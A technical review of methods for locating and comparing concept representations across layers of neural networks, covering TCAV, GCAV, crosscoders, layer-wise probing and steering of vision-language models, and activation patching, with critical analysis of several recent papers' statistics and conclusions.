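Cosine similarity between vectors from different layers can mislead even when the layers have the same size, because the network transforms activations from one layer to the next. Suppose a layer rotates every activation by a quarter turn, so that (a₁, a₂) becomes (−a₂, a₁). A "dog" vector (1, 0) then becomes (0, 1). These two vectors represent the same concept, but their cosine similarity is 0. The vector (1, 0) at the later layer comes from (0, −1) at the earlier one, so it could represent a different concept from the original "dog"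 vector, even though their cosine similarity is 1.

Cosine similarity is more informative within a residual stream, because each layer adds to the existing activation. Let f map activations at one layer to those at a later layer, and let F be everything the layers in between add. Adding a concept vector v at the earlier layer then changes the later activation by

$$f(a+v)-f(a)=v+\big[F(a+v)-F(a)\big]$$

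If the layers in between don't respond to v, the concept's direction at the earlier layer, then v reaches the later layer unchanged. A high cosine similarity between the two layers' directions for the concept therefore suggests that the later layer still represents it along v. A low similarity is ambiguous, since the network may have dropped the concept or encoded it differently.

### Measuring influence with TCAV

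Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how concept vectors affect a classifier's output. To test whether "striped" matters for the class "zebra", one trains a linear probe to separate striped images from random ones and uses its weights as the concept vector v. If h(a) is the network's zebra score as a function of the activation a at the chosen layer, the directional derivative for an image x is

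$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h(a+\epsilon v)-h(a)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

It is positive if a tiny step along v raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images X for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X:S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

If the step raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of the increase, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly for every image still gets a 1.

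Random vectors can also get high scores, so TCAV includes a comparison with them. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) usually train 30 vectors per concept, each with the same concept images but a different random set. They also train vectors to separate two random sets, and use Welch's t-test to check whether the two groups' mean scores differ. The mean for random vectors is often close to 0.5, so a higher score suggests a positive influence and a lower score a negative one.

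TCAV does not give useful scores at a layer followed only by linear operations. The gradient there is the same for every image, so each concept vector scores exactly 0 or 1.

At other layers, the chain rule gives a reason to expect agreement. If J is the matrix of derivatives of f at a, a small step v₁ at the earlier layer arrives at the later layer as Jv₁, and

$$\nabla h_1\cdot v_1=\nabla h_2\cdot(Jv_1)$$

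Here h₁ and h₂ give the class score as functions of the earlier and later layers' activations. The same change to the network therefore has the same TCAV score at both layers. If "striped" vectors trained separately at the two layers get different scores, they can't represent the same change.

### A test of consistency across layers

Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other at a later layer, for every input. They measure departures from this with the consistency error:

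$$\epsilon=\lVert f(a_1+v_1)-(a_2+v_2)\rVert,\qquad a_2=f(a_1)$$

They typically scaled the vectors to 1% of the average activation length, so that the changed activations stayed realistic. For a given v₁, they compared several choices of v₂:

- a **trained** vector, from a probe for the same concept at the later layer
- an **optimised** vector, adjusted by gradient descent to make the error as small as possible
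- a **projected** vector, obtained by applying f to v₁ itself
- a **random** vector, either a random direction or the weights of a probe that separates two sets of random images

Near the end of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the trained vectors for "striped" had a smaller error than random vectors but a larger error than optimised ones. The separately trained vectors therefore had something in common but were less consistent than they could have been.

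Even the optimised vectors left some error. Nicolson and colleagues prove that perfect consistency requires f to be a linear function plus a periodic one that repeats after every step of v₁, and ordinary network layers don't have this form. A ReLU, for instance, replaces negative values with zero, so adding 0.5 to an input of 1 raises its output by 0.5, but adding 0.5 to an input of −1 changes nothing. No single v₂ can match both cases. Since this applies to almost any v₁, including a random one, an error above zero is weak evidence that a concept has changed. Comparing trained, optimised and random vectors is more informative.

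The gap between trained and optimised vectors could also come from using probes. If the network between two layers multiplies activations by a matrix M, the class-mean vector d becomes Md, which is consistent. But if the earlier layer's ideal probe is w, the later layer's ideal probe is (M⁻¹)ᵀw, while the consistent vector is Mw. For example, if M triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and w is (1, 1), the ideal probe points along (1/3, 1) and the consistent vector along (3, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, even though the network has preserved the concept perfectly. Repeating the experiment with class-mean vectors would show how much of the inconsistency comes from using probes.

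### When neighbouring layers disagree

Results from different layers can differ enough to reverse a conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of images containing several shapes with different colours and textures, and trained a small network to recognise classes such as "solid red squares". Measured with TCAV, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on this class at the network's fourth layer and a negative one at the fifth. Probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at each layer tested, so accuracy is no basis for preferring one result.

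The dataset offers a hint because its classes have known definitions. An image doesn't contain solid red squares just because it contains crosses, so a network that uses the concepts correctly should treat crosses as irrelevant or as evidence against the class. The negative result fits this better. Researchers rarely have such a reference for ordinary photographs. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared irrelevant to "tiger" and "leopard" at earlier layers but had a positive influence near the end, though probes detected stripes with over 96% accuracy throughout.

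A similar reversal appeared in a melanoma classifier, where "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at a later layer. This is weaker evidence, since the later layer is the final block of a ResNet-50. Nicolson and colleagues exclude that block from their ImageNet experiments because only linear operations follow it.

To find out how common disagreement is, they computed a layer consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class:

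$$S_{\text{consistent}}=|2(p-0.5)|$$

Here p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the mean for random vectors. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for eight layers of ResNet-50. If each of eight layers had a random direction, the average would be about 0.27. Still, for 23% of the pairs on Elements and 14% of those for ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest, giving a result of 0.5 or less.

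Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. They generated images that strongly match the "car" vector at successive layers of ResNet-50. The images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable sections of cars. If so, TCAV tests a different version of "car" at each layer, and its scores can differ between layers and all be correct.

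But a vector can also change because it mixes in other concepts. In a version of Elements where only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles". The network had correctly classified every striped triangle in the test set, so it probably didn't rely on colour. The "red" vector had instead become similar to the "triangle" vector. If the amount of mixing varies with depth, TCAV scores can change without any change in how the network uses "red". Testing several layers, as recommended, reveals these differences but doesn't explain them.

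### Combining the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement by building a global concept activation vector from all the selected layers:

1. For each layer, an autoencoder compresses the concept vectors to a common size and learns to restore them.
2. Another network aligns the compressed vectors. Its training pulls together vectors for the same concept from different layers and pushes them away from vectors trained on random images.
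3. An attention-based module combines the aligned vectors and averages them into one.
4. Each layer's decoder converts the result back into a vector for that layer, which then goes through the usual TCAV procedure.

He and colleagues tested nine pairs of a concept and a class on three image classifiers. Averaged over these pairs, the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell from 0.168 to 0.053 in GoogleNet, from 0.096 to 0.045 in ResNet50V2 and from 0.108 to 0.034 in MobileNetV2. Some of the results for GoogleNet were:

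| Concept and class | Mean score, separate vectors | Mean score, GCAV | Standard deviation, separate vectors | Standard deviation, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, zebra | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged, zebra | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| Dotted, zebra | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| Cobwebbed, spider web | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.140 | 0.109 |

Much of this reduction is built in. While training the module that combines the layers, He and colleagues minimise the variance of the TCAV scores s over L layers, averaged over N samples:

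$$\mathcal L_{\text{var}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}\big(s_1^{(i)},\ldots,s_L^{(i)}\big)$$

This term has three times the weight of the term that keeps the combined vector close to the original vectors. Lower variation therefore shows that the training achieved its goal, and would be expected even if the layers represented different things.

The method can also change which concepts seem to matter. The average score for "zigzagged" fell to 0.503, close to what random vectors often get. He et al. consider "zigzagged" irrelevant to zebras and count the drop as an improvement, but nobody knows how much GoogleNet relies on zigzags.

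GCAV made TCAV scores harder to manipulate. He et al. altered the "dotted" images so that their activations at one GoogleNet layer resembled those of striped images. At that layer, the TCAV score for "dotted" and "zebra" rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with the layer's separate vector, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with GCAV. Averaged over layers, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 with separate vectors and from 0.37 to 0.53 with GCAV. Combining many layers can limit the damage from an attack on one of them, whether or not the layers share a concept.

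### One concept or an average

Suppose a concept has a TCAV score of 0.9 at two early layers and 0.1 at two late ones. A combined vector that scores 0.5 at every layer would be perfectly consistent but would hide this reversal. The variance term removes differences between layers whether they are measurement noise or a real change.

Researchers could also get identical TCAV scores at every later layer without combining anything, by carrying a vector from an early layer forward through the network with the Jacobian matrix J for each image. By the chain rule, this would work for any starting layer and even for a random vector, so constant scores can't identify the concept that the layers supposedly share.

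Evidence for a shared concept would have to come from something the training didn't optimise. If the global vector for "striped" describes one concept, a small step along its early-layer version should produce roughly the step in later layers that their decoders predict. The consistency error should be lower than for other concepts' vectors and ideally close to that of an optimised vector.

GCAV also needs a null baseline. Researchers could run the full procedure on early-layer "striped" vectors and late-layer "dotted" vectors labeled as a single concept. If the scores become as even across layers as they do for a real concept, even scores are not evidence that the layers agree. This could plausibly happen because the alignment step contrasts concepts only with random vectors, not with one another. On a dataset such as Elements, researchers could also check whether the global vector recovers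 a concept's known effect better than the best single layer does.

If the reversal between layers recurs with new images, new random sets and class-mean vectors, and if adding each layer's vector moves the output in the direction its score predicts, then the reversal is real and averaging would have removed it. The main experiments on GCAV include none of these tests. In some images from those experiments, the combined "striped" vector highlights the zebra more precisely than the separate vectors do. This suggests that the combination keeps relevant information, but averaging out noise could also make the highlighting more precise.

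### Dictionaries that span several layers

SAEs trained separately at each layer have no built-in link between their entries. Researchers can match similar entries afterwards, as they do for repeated runs, or train one dictionary on all the layers together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced such a joint dictionary, called a crosscoder, in 2024. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, give its equations, which in the notation used for SAEs become

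$$z=\Pi\Big(\sum_{\ell}W_\ell h_\ell+b\Big),\qquad \hat h_\ell=U_\ell z+b_\ell$$

The encoder combines the activations h from all layers into one list z, with one activation per dictionary entry. Each layer has its own decoder U, so an entry has a separate concept vector at every layer. The vectors for "dog" at layers 5 and 12 can therefore point in unrelated directions, and there is no need to compare them by cosine similarity.

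A crosscoder still restricts how a concept can change with depth. Entry i contributes z_i times its concept vector at each layer, so the relative size of its contributions to any two layers is the same for every input. If "dog" appears at layer 5 for sharp photographs but only at layer 12 for blurred ones, the dictionary needs at least two entries for "dog".

A shared entry also doesn't guarantee that every layer contains the concept. The encoder can use information from layer 12 to reconstruct layer 5, and the training loss adds up the errors for each layer. One way to locate an entry is to measure the length of its concept vector at each layer. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares training checkpoints instead of layers, uses relative lengths to decide which entries the checkpoints share.

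Demou and colleagues found that lengths can be misleading for layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four text-only models and calculated a coherence for every entry:

$$C_i=\frac{\sum_\ell q_{i\ell}}{\max_\ell q_{i\ell}}$$

Coherence is 1 if a crosscoder entry depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. Average coherence was above 7 when dependence on each layer was measured by the length of the entry's concept vector for that layer. It fell to about 2 when dependence was measured by how much the entry's activation changed after all of that layer's activations were set to zero at the crosscoder's input. A typical entry therefore helped reconstruct all eight layers but took its information from about two.

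The zeroing test can reveal when an entry looks shared only because its activation correlates with what other layers contain. But it can't prove that a concept is absent from the remaining layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so an encoder can detect "dog" at one layer without using the copies at the others.

To make entries depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues linked the layers' encoder and decoder weights and randomly hid whole layers from the encoder during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them. Average coherence in the zeroing test roughly doubled, which isn't surprising because hiding layers penalises entries that rely on just one. Reconstruction error also fell by 25–50%, and a language model classified 3 to 13 times as many entries as having a coherent meaning. These two gains are better evidence that the entries improved.

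Other methods link pairs of layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the sparse features at each layer to predict those at the next. In eight language models, features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with comparable methods, though here too the training objective rewards the correspondence.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, assign each activation at a lower layer to one concept vector and use that vector to help reconstruct a higher layer. To test the vectors, they removed the chosen direction from sentence representations and measured how well a probe could still classify the sentences. Removing cross-layer vectors reduced accuracy more than removing vectors from a single-layer version in nine of 12 combinations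 of model and dataset. Several of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so using two layers helped in some cases but not reliably.

All of these experiments used text-only models. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies crosscoders to VLMs, but it compares compressed and uncompressed models rather than layers.

### TCAV-like scores in a multimodal model

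*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* adapts TCAV to OpenFlamingo, a family of VLMs that generate text. A generative model has no fixed output for a class such as "malignant", so the researchers use the log-probability that the model answers a question about a skin lesion with that word.

They also replace hand-labelled concept images. A separate CLIP-type model scores how well each image matches each of up to 20,000 words. For every word, a regularised linear regression then predicts these scores from OpenFlamingo's activations at the last token of the prompt, and its weights give the concept vector v. The importance of concept k is the average directional derivative over N images:

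$$\psi_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

Here S is the log-probability of the answer. Unlike the TCAV score, this average accounts for the size of each effect. The significance test also differs. The researchers repeat the analysis on resampled images and test whether the mean importance differs from zero, with a strict correction for the number of concepts. Because the test doesn't compare concepts with random vectors, a very small but stable effect can pass, especially with more repetitions.

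To validate the scores, the researchers fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on synthetic images in which they controlled how eight pairs of features, such as squares and circles, related to the label. Across 800 measurements, the scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the features' actual effects on the answer. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but the method failed for the two pairs about an object's position in the image.

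In a harder test, a feature was negatively correlated with the label during fine-tuning but positively correlated with it in the images used for the analysis. The method found the correct direction of the feature's influence in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates CLIP scores with the model's answers. This is good evidence that the first method's scores reflect more than correlations in the chosen images.

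On skin images, highly ranked concepts included "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that best matched these concepts actually showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Adding purple dots to images of plain skin raised the predicted probability of malignancy in the settings where the ranking had suggested it would.

The paper reports no comparison between layers. In the synthetic tests, the activations always came from the final transformer block, even when the researchers fine-tuned the fourth block from the end instead. The timing and chest X-ray experiments also used the final layer, and one example with a 9B model used the self-attention module of layer 25. The results with purple dots confirm that OpenFlamingo responds to ink, whichever layer the concept vector came from, but not that thousands of other concepts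 are in the right order.

The final block is also an unusual place to measure importance, because only the final normalisation and the conversion into word probabilities come after it. A concept's score there depends mainly on how far its vector points towards the word "malignant" in the output vocabulary. At an earlier layer, the score would also depend on how later layers process the concept, so the ranking could differ between the two layers even if each ranking were correct for its own layer.

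Checking this would take little computing time. A single run on one graphics card took about 60 to 90 seconds per layer, even with 20,000 concepts. Covering all 32 language-model layers of OpenFlamingo-4B should therefore take less than an hour, although repeating the run on resampled images would multiply that time.

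## What probing and intervention show about depth

A layer profile can show where a probe detects a concept, where changing the concept's representation alters the model's output, or which layer's activations work best for a task. Researchers use all three kinds of profile to say at what depth a VLM handles a concept, but the profiles can peak at different layers of the same model.

| Profile | What the researcher does at each layer | What else affects the curve |
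|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Trains a probe to predict the concept | Pooling, token position, amount of training data |
| Causal effect | Changes the activations and measures the change in output | Token position, size of the change, how the output is scored |
| Task usefulness | Passes that layer's activations on and measures accuracy | The task, and which layer the next component was trained on |

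A concept can stay decodable in the visual tokens long after it stops having any effect there. Suppose the visual tokens contain "dog" from layer 5 of the language model onwards, and attention copies it to the last text token at layer 15. The residual stream keeps the original copy, so a probe on the visual tokens detects "dog" from layer 5 to the end. But removing "dog" from the visual tokens changes the answer only before layer 15. After that, a researcher would have to remove it from the last text token.

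A layer's usefulness for a task can differ from both. A late layer of the vision encoder may represent "dog" clearly but have lost the small details needed to read the dog's name tag.

### Probing driving scenes layer by layer

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of the vision encoder and language model, and at the projector's output. They studied five VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present, how many traffic barrels there are, which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which way a bicycle is moving. They repeated this at distances from 5 to 50 metres.

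Some of their concepts have two possible values and others have five, so they rescaled accuracy to make 0 the chance level and 1 a perfect score:

$$a'=\max\!\left(\frac{a-a_{\text{chance}}}{1-a_{\text{chance}}},\,0\right)$$

For the presence of a nearby object, rescaled probe accuracy rises from chance in the first layers of the vision encoder to almost perfect in its middle-to-late layers. The vision encoder represents a pedestrian less clearly at 50 metres, and in Ovis2.5 the rescaled accuracy rises by another 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The layers in which the model detects a pedestrian therefore depend on how far away the pedestrian is.

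Pooling changes the profile for the blinkers even more. When the researchers averaged all the patches, rescaled accuracy stayed close to zero throughout the vision encoder, then jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. When they averaged the left and right halves separately and gave the probe both vectors, accuracy at 5 metres already reached about 85% in the vision encoder of Ovis2.5 and 73% in that of Qwen3-VL. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that the language model works out which blinker is on.

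Averaging over all patches discards their arrangement. If one patch contains a lit blinker and another an unlit one, swapping them leaves the mean unchanged, so a probe can't distinguish left from right unless the patches also encode their own positions. Averaging each half of the image separately preserves the difference. The late jump could therefore show where the model turns the arrangement of patches into a direction that represents "left". It doesn't show that the vision encoder lacks information about the blinkers.

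It is uncertain whether the jump in probe accuracy reflects depth, because the probes receive only pooled patches in the vision encoder but also receive the last text token in the language model. The jump could come entirely from that token, at the point where attention moves the answer into it. Training separate probes on the visual tokens and the last token at every layer would separate the effect of depth from that of token position.

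With the two halves kept apart, probes detected the bicycle's orientation well in the vision encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL at short distances. But unlike with the blinkers, the language models didn't turn it into an equally clear direction. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck for orientation is the language model at short range and the vision encoder at long range.

Small differences between layers mean little in these profiles. For concepts with two values, the accuracy at each point was measured on only 100 test images. With average pooling, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 8 percentage points below the measured accuracy. A jump from 10% to 90% is far larger than that margin, but the peak of a nearly flat curve could be at any of its layers.

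### When a probe does better than the model

Theodoridis and colleagues also trained probes on only the last token at the final layer, whose activation determines the next word, and compared them with the models' own answers. These are some of the results at the shortest distance:

| Concept | Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which blinker is on | InternVL3.5 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
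| Which blinker is on | VST after supervised fine-tuning | 58.0% | 98.1% |
| Which blinker is on | VST after reinforcement learning | 81.0% | 99.7% |
| Number of barrels | InternVL3.5 | 74.2% | 96.1% |
| Number of pedestrians | Ovis2.5 | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| Direction of a bicycle | Qwen3-VL | 40.0% | 75.0% |

A failure is called perceptual if neither the probe nor the model succeeds, and cognitive if the probe succeeds but the model doesn't. InternVL3.5 shows a clear cognitive failure, performing at chance even though a linear probe can read off the blinker almost perfectly.

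However, the probe learns from 400 labelled images per class, while the model answers without any such training, so some of the gap may reflect what the probe learned about the simulator's images. Theodoridis and colleagues found another partial explanation in the models' word scores. In many cases, a sparse classifier could nearly close the gap using the scores of a few words similar to the answers, such as variants of "none" alongside "no". The models had apparently spread the right answer over several words, none of which scored high enough to be chosen.

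Measured accuracy also depends on the prompt. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL named the correct blinker in every test image when the prompt listed the possible answers. When the researchers left out the list and compared the scores of "left" and "right", their accuracy fell to 50% and 52%. Under the second procedure, these models would also seem unable to use what they encode.

### Control tasks

A control task tests how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own ability to learn. The researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts that probe's accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is called selectivity.

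A probe on high-dimensional activations can reach perfect training accuracy even if the activations don't encode the concept. In the driving study, the language-model probes for average-pooled activations had 4,096 inputs, and a two-value concept had 800 training images. A linear classifier with that many inputs can fit any labelling of 800 linearly independent vectors, including random labels. Theodoridis and colleagues avoid this problem by testing their probes on images from a simulated town that they didn't use for training.

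Shuffling the labels would be a poor control task because the test images come from a new town. A probe can memorise random labels for the training images, but these don't carry over to the test images, so its test accuracy will be about 50% at every layer. The arbitrary labels need to depend on something that recurs in both towns. For example, a researcher could randomly assign each weather setting to class A or B and test on the same settings in the new town. If a probe learned this grouping well, high accuracy on a real concept at that layer would be weaker evidence that the model itself treats the concept as a unit.

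Correcting for a control task can change where a layer profile peaks. Suppose a probe detects a concept with 90% accuracy at layer 5 and 92% at layer 20, while the control probe reaches 55% and 80%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is then 35 points at layer 5 and 12 at layer 20. Raw accuracy is higher at layer 20, but the case for a dedicated representation is stronger at layer 5, which a control run at only one layer would not reveal.

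Theodoridis and colleagues used other checks instead of control tasks. At the final layer, the probe vectors for the presence of a pedestrian and of a barrel resembled each other more than they resembled the vectors for other concepts, although the resemblance was weaker in InternVL3.5. The two vectors for orientation had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20. Probes trained on simulated images detected the presence of pedestrians in real photographs with 82–98% accuracy and their number with 62–90% accuracy. These checks make it unlikely that the presence and count probes learned only quirks of the simulator, but they don't show whether the same probes could have learned an arbitrary grouping equally well.

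The researchers also steered the models with the probe vectors. Steering with the presence vectors changed the description as intended in 94–100% of valid cases, far more often than the attention probes of Savietto and colleagues changed colours in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of five steering strengths worked, and they report no comparison with random vectors tested at the same five strengths.

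In DriveFusionQA, steering changed the pedestrian count in only 3 of 38 valid cases, although probes detected that count well. The count may have little causal effect despite being decodable, but the researchers didn't search thoroughly for the best layer or token position. They steered each concept only at the earliest language-model layer where its probe was accurate, so the experiment provides no causal profile across layers to compare with the probing profile.

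### Choosing a peak layer for every sample

Measuring how an intervention's effect varies with depth requires applying the same intervention at many layers. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered six VLMs, including Gemma 3 4B and 27B, one language-model layer at a time. They computed class-mean vectors from 100 image pairs per concept, using the last token, and added them without rescaling. The concepts fell into four categories: entities such as "cat", visual styles, emotions, and abstract concepts such as "justice".

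Each sample's peak layer was the one where steering made the generated text most similar to the target concept, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. In both Gemma models, the peak layers for entities formed two clusters, one in the middle and one at the end. Emotions mostly peaked in the middle and abstract concepts late, while styles peaked across a wide range of layers. The distributions of peak layers were similar in the two Gemma models but differed in other model families.

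Deng and colleagues take the late peaks as a sign that the model assembles abstract concepts shortly before it produces text. But they also extracted the vectors differently for different categories. For entities, they used pairs of photographs with and without the object and asked for a concise description. For abstract concepts, they compared unrelated photographs with opposite meanings, such as peace and war, and asked for the image's deep meaning. The vectors for "cat" and "peace" can therefore differ in length and in how much irrelevant content they include, and either difference could move the peak.

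At five times the original steering strength, success remained high in the middle layers but fell sharply near the output, even though the text's similarity to the concept was highest at this strength. A strong vector can fill the text with related words without producing a sensible description, so the best layer depends on whether the researcher measures similarity or success.

Every sample has a peak layer, even if steering fails at every layer. For abstract concepts, the steering success rate at the best layer was 30% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in the 27B model. Small changes in wording may therefore have decided which layer scored highest for many samples.

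### Why the two entity peaks need a noise check

If two layers have the same true effect, random variation will make one the peak for some samples and the other for the rest. The histogram of peak layers then has two clusters, although there's only one kind of sample. Deng and colleagues considered this possibility for the peaks at layers 19 and 33. They grouped the samples by peak layer, averaged the similarity scores in each group, and found that the groups clearly differed at those two layers. They concluded that noise couldn't explain the pattern.

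This comparison can't rule out noise, because the grouping itself creates a difference. Let X and Y be a sample's scores at the two layers, with the same mean and independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. Among the samples where X is higher, the expected difference is

$$\mathbb E[X-Y\mid X>Y]=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\approx1.13\,\sigma$$

Among the others, it's just as large in the opposite direction. With σ = 0.1, the group averages would differ by 0.11 at each sample's chosen pair of layers, even though the layers are equally effective for every sample.

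The study also found that the words in the two groups overlapped in meaning, as did their concept vectors, as one would expect if chance had divided the samples. However, the group with late peaks reportedly had higher scores throughout the layers, which independent noise at layers 19 and 33 wouldn't produce. The groups may really differ, but a fair test would have to choose each sample's peak from one set of steering runs and compare the groups on another.

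### Localised or distributed?

Deng and colleagues also argue that models store entities in a few layers and spread abstract concepts over many. They measure this spread as one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The index is 1 if steering has the same effect at every layer and near 0 if a single layer accounts for almost all of the effect. They applied it to three measures of the effect: how often GPT-4o judged the steering successful, how similar the text was to the concept, and the logit boost, which is the factor by which steering multiplies the exponential of the target word's score.

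| Measure | Entities, 4B | Abstract concepts, 4B | Entities, 27B | Abstract concepts, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.012 | 0.307 | 0.099 | 0.410 |
| Similarity | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Logit boost | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.972 |

The contrast is large only for the success rate. It's small for the logit boost, and for similarity it's tiny and changes direction between the two Gemma models.

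A lenient judge could produce much of the contrast in the success rate. The judge, GPT-4o, was allowed to count an attempt as successful if the description already contained the concept and steering preserved it, which is more likely for "complexity" than for "cat". Suppose steering succeeds 60% of the time at 3 of 30 layers and never at the others. The index is 0.10. If the judge accepts an extra 10% of attempts at every layer, the index rises to 0.66, even though steering works at no more layers than before. Subtracting the success rate measured without steering would remove this problem.

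The other two rows show the reverse of what would be expected. A description usually has some similarity to a concept even without steering, so the index for similarity should be fairly high. The logit boost grows exponentially, so a few layers should dominate and its index should be low. The table may list the Gini coefficient itself, though additional processing of the scores could also explain these values. If the success-rate row also contains Gini coefficients, entities are the more widely distributed category, so this needs checking before anyone relies on the result.

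The logit boost causes a further difficulty when the researchers subtract concept vectors. In deeper layers, subtraction made the models mention the target object less often, yet its logit boost rose to between 10⁶ and 10⁸. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model compensates by paying more attention to the image. There's a simpler possibility. A model converts its word scores z into probabilities with

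$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 18 to every word's score multiplies each exponential by about 66 million but leaves the probabilities the same. The logit boost would therefore show an enormous effect even though the output hasn't changed. Comparing the target's score with those of other words would show whether the model favours it.

### Activation patching

Steering adds a vector that the researcher has constructed. Activation patching instead copies activations from one run of the model into another:

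1. Run the model on a clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that leads to a different answer.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one.
4. Measure how much of the original answer returns.

If m is a score for the original answer, such as its logit minus that of the alternative, the recovery is

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

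A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restores the answer. In a model that receives the image only at the input, patching every token position at one layer would always do this, because later layers depend only on the patched activations. Researchers therefore patch only some positions, and the profile shows where the relevant information is at each depth. In the earlier example, patching the visual tokens would restore "dog" before layer 15, and patching the last token would restore it afterwards.

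The corruption determines which information the patch has to restore. Suppose a model can name the colour of a car only if it has both located the car and identified the colour. Let o be 1 if it has located the car and 0 if not, let k be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the score for "red" be m = o × k. Heavy noise in the image sets both o and k to 0. Recolouring the car changes only k, from 1 to −1. The table shows how much of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores each patch transfers:

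| Patch | Noisy image | Recoloured car |
|---|---|---|
| Clean colour into the corrupted run | 0% | 100% |
| Clean location into the corrupted run | 0% | 0% |
| Corrupted colour into the clean run | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted location into the clean run | 100% | 0% |

When the corruption is noise, restoring the colour seems useless because the model still can't find the car, but the same patch restores the answer completely when the corruption only recolours the car. If the model represents location and colour at different layers, the two corruptions will therefore produce different layer profiles. Copying activations in the opposite direction also changes the result. Noise can also create activations that ordinary photographs never produce.

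Pairs of images that differ in one respect make it clearer what a patch restores. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs instead of Gaussian noise. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, it uses activation patching to compare the roles of cross-attention in the VLM BLIP and self-attention in LLaVA. Du and colleagues' experiments with recoloured objects in Qwen3-VL follow the same principle, though they change the image features entering at different layers. Activation patching would also suit the simulated driving scenes and would show the depth at which the models use the information that the probes detect.

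Deng and colleagues similarly compared steering with a real change of image. They measured how much the target word's score changed when they steered an image without the concept, then divided this by the change when they used an image that contained it. In the Gemma models this ratio was 0.92–0.98 for entities and 0.84 for abstract concepts, so the vectors changed the word's score by nearly as much as the real concept did. But two changes can have the same effect on one word and still work through different layers, so the ratio doesn't validate the peak layers.

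### A layer that stayed the same

Some layer choices are very stable under the variations that researchers have tested. Qi, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance*, looked for the language-model layer where attention to the image changes most as a VLM reads a question. If A is the attention from word i of the question to visual token j, the shift is

$$\Delta A_{i,j}=\max(A_{i,j}-A_{i-1,j},\,0)$$

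The method kept only increases, considered only informative words such as nouns and verbs, and averaged over the half of the attention heads with the largest shifts. The layer with the highest total then provided a map of the image regions relevant to the question.

The selected layer was 11 in LLaVA-1.5 7B and 18 in Qwen3-VL 8B in all ten random samples of 50 questions. Five samples came from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs, and five from MathVista, which contains mathematical problems with images. The choice therefore hardly depends on which questions a researcher samples, even across these quite different tasks.

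The top layer's lead is sometimes narrow. In one TextVQA sample, layer 18 of Qwen3-VL had a total shift of 0.124 and layer 13 had 0.118, while layer 14 had only 0.073. A modest change in the definition of the shift could therefore move the peak from layer 18 to layer 13. Qi and colleagues didn't test whether the same layer would still rank first if they included all words, used all attention heads, counted decreases as well as increases, or measured saliency by removing parts of the image.

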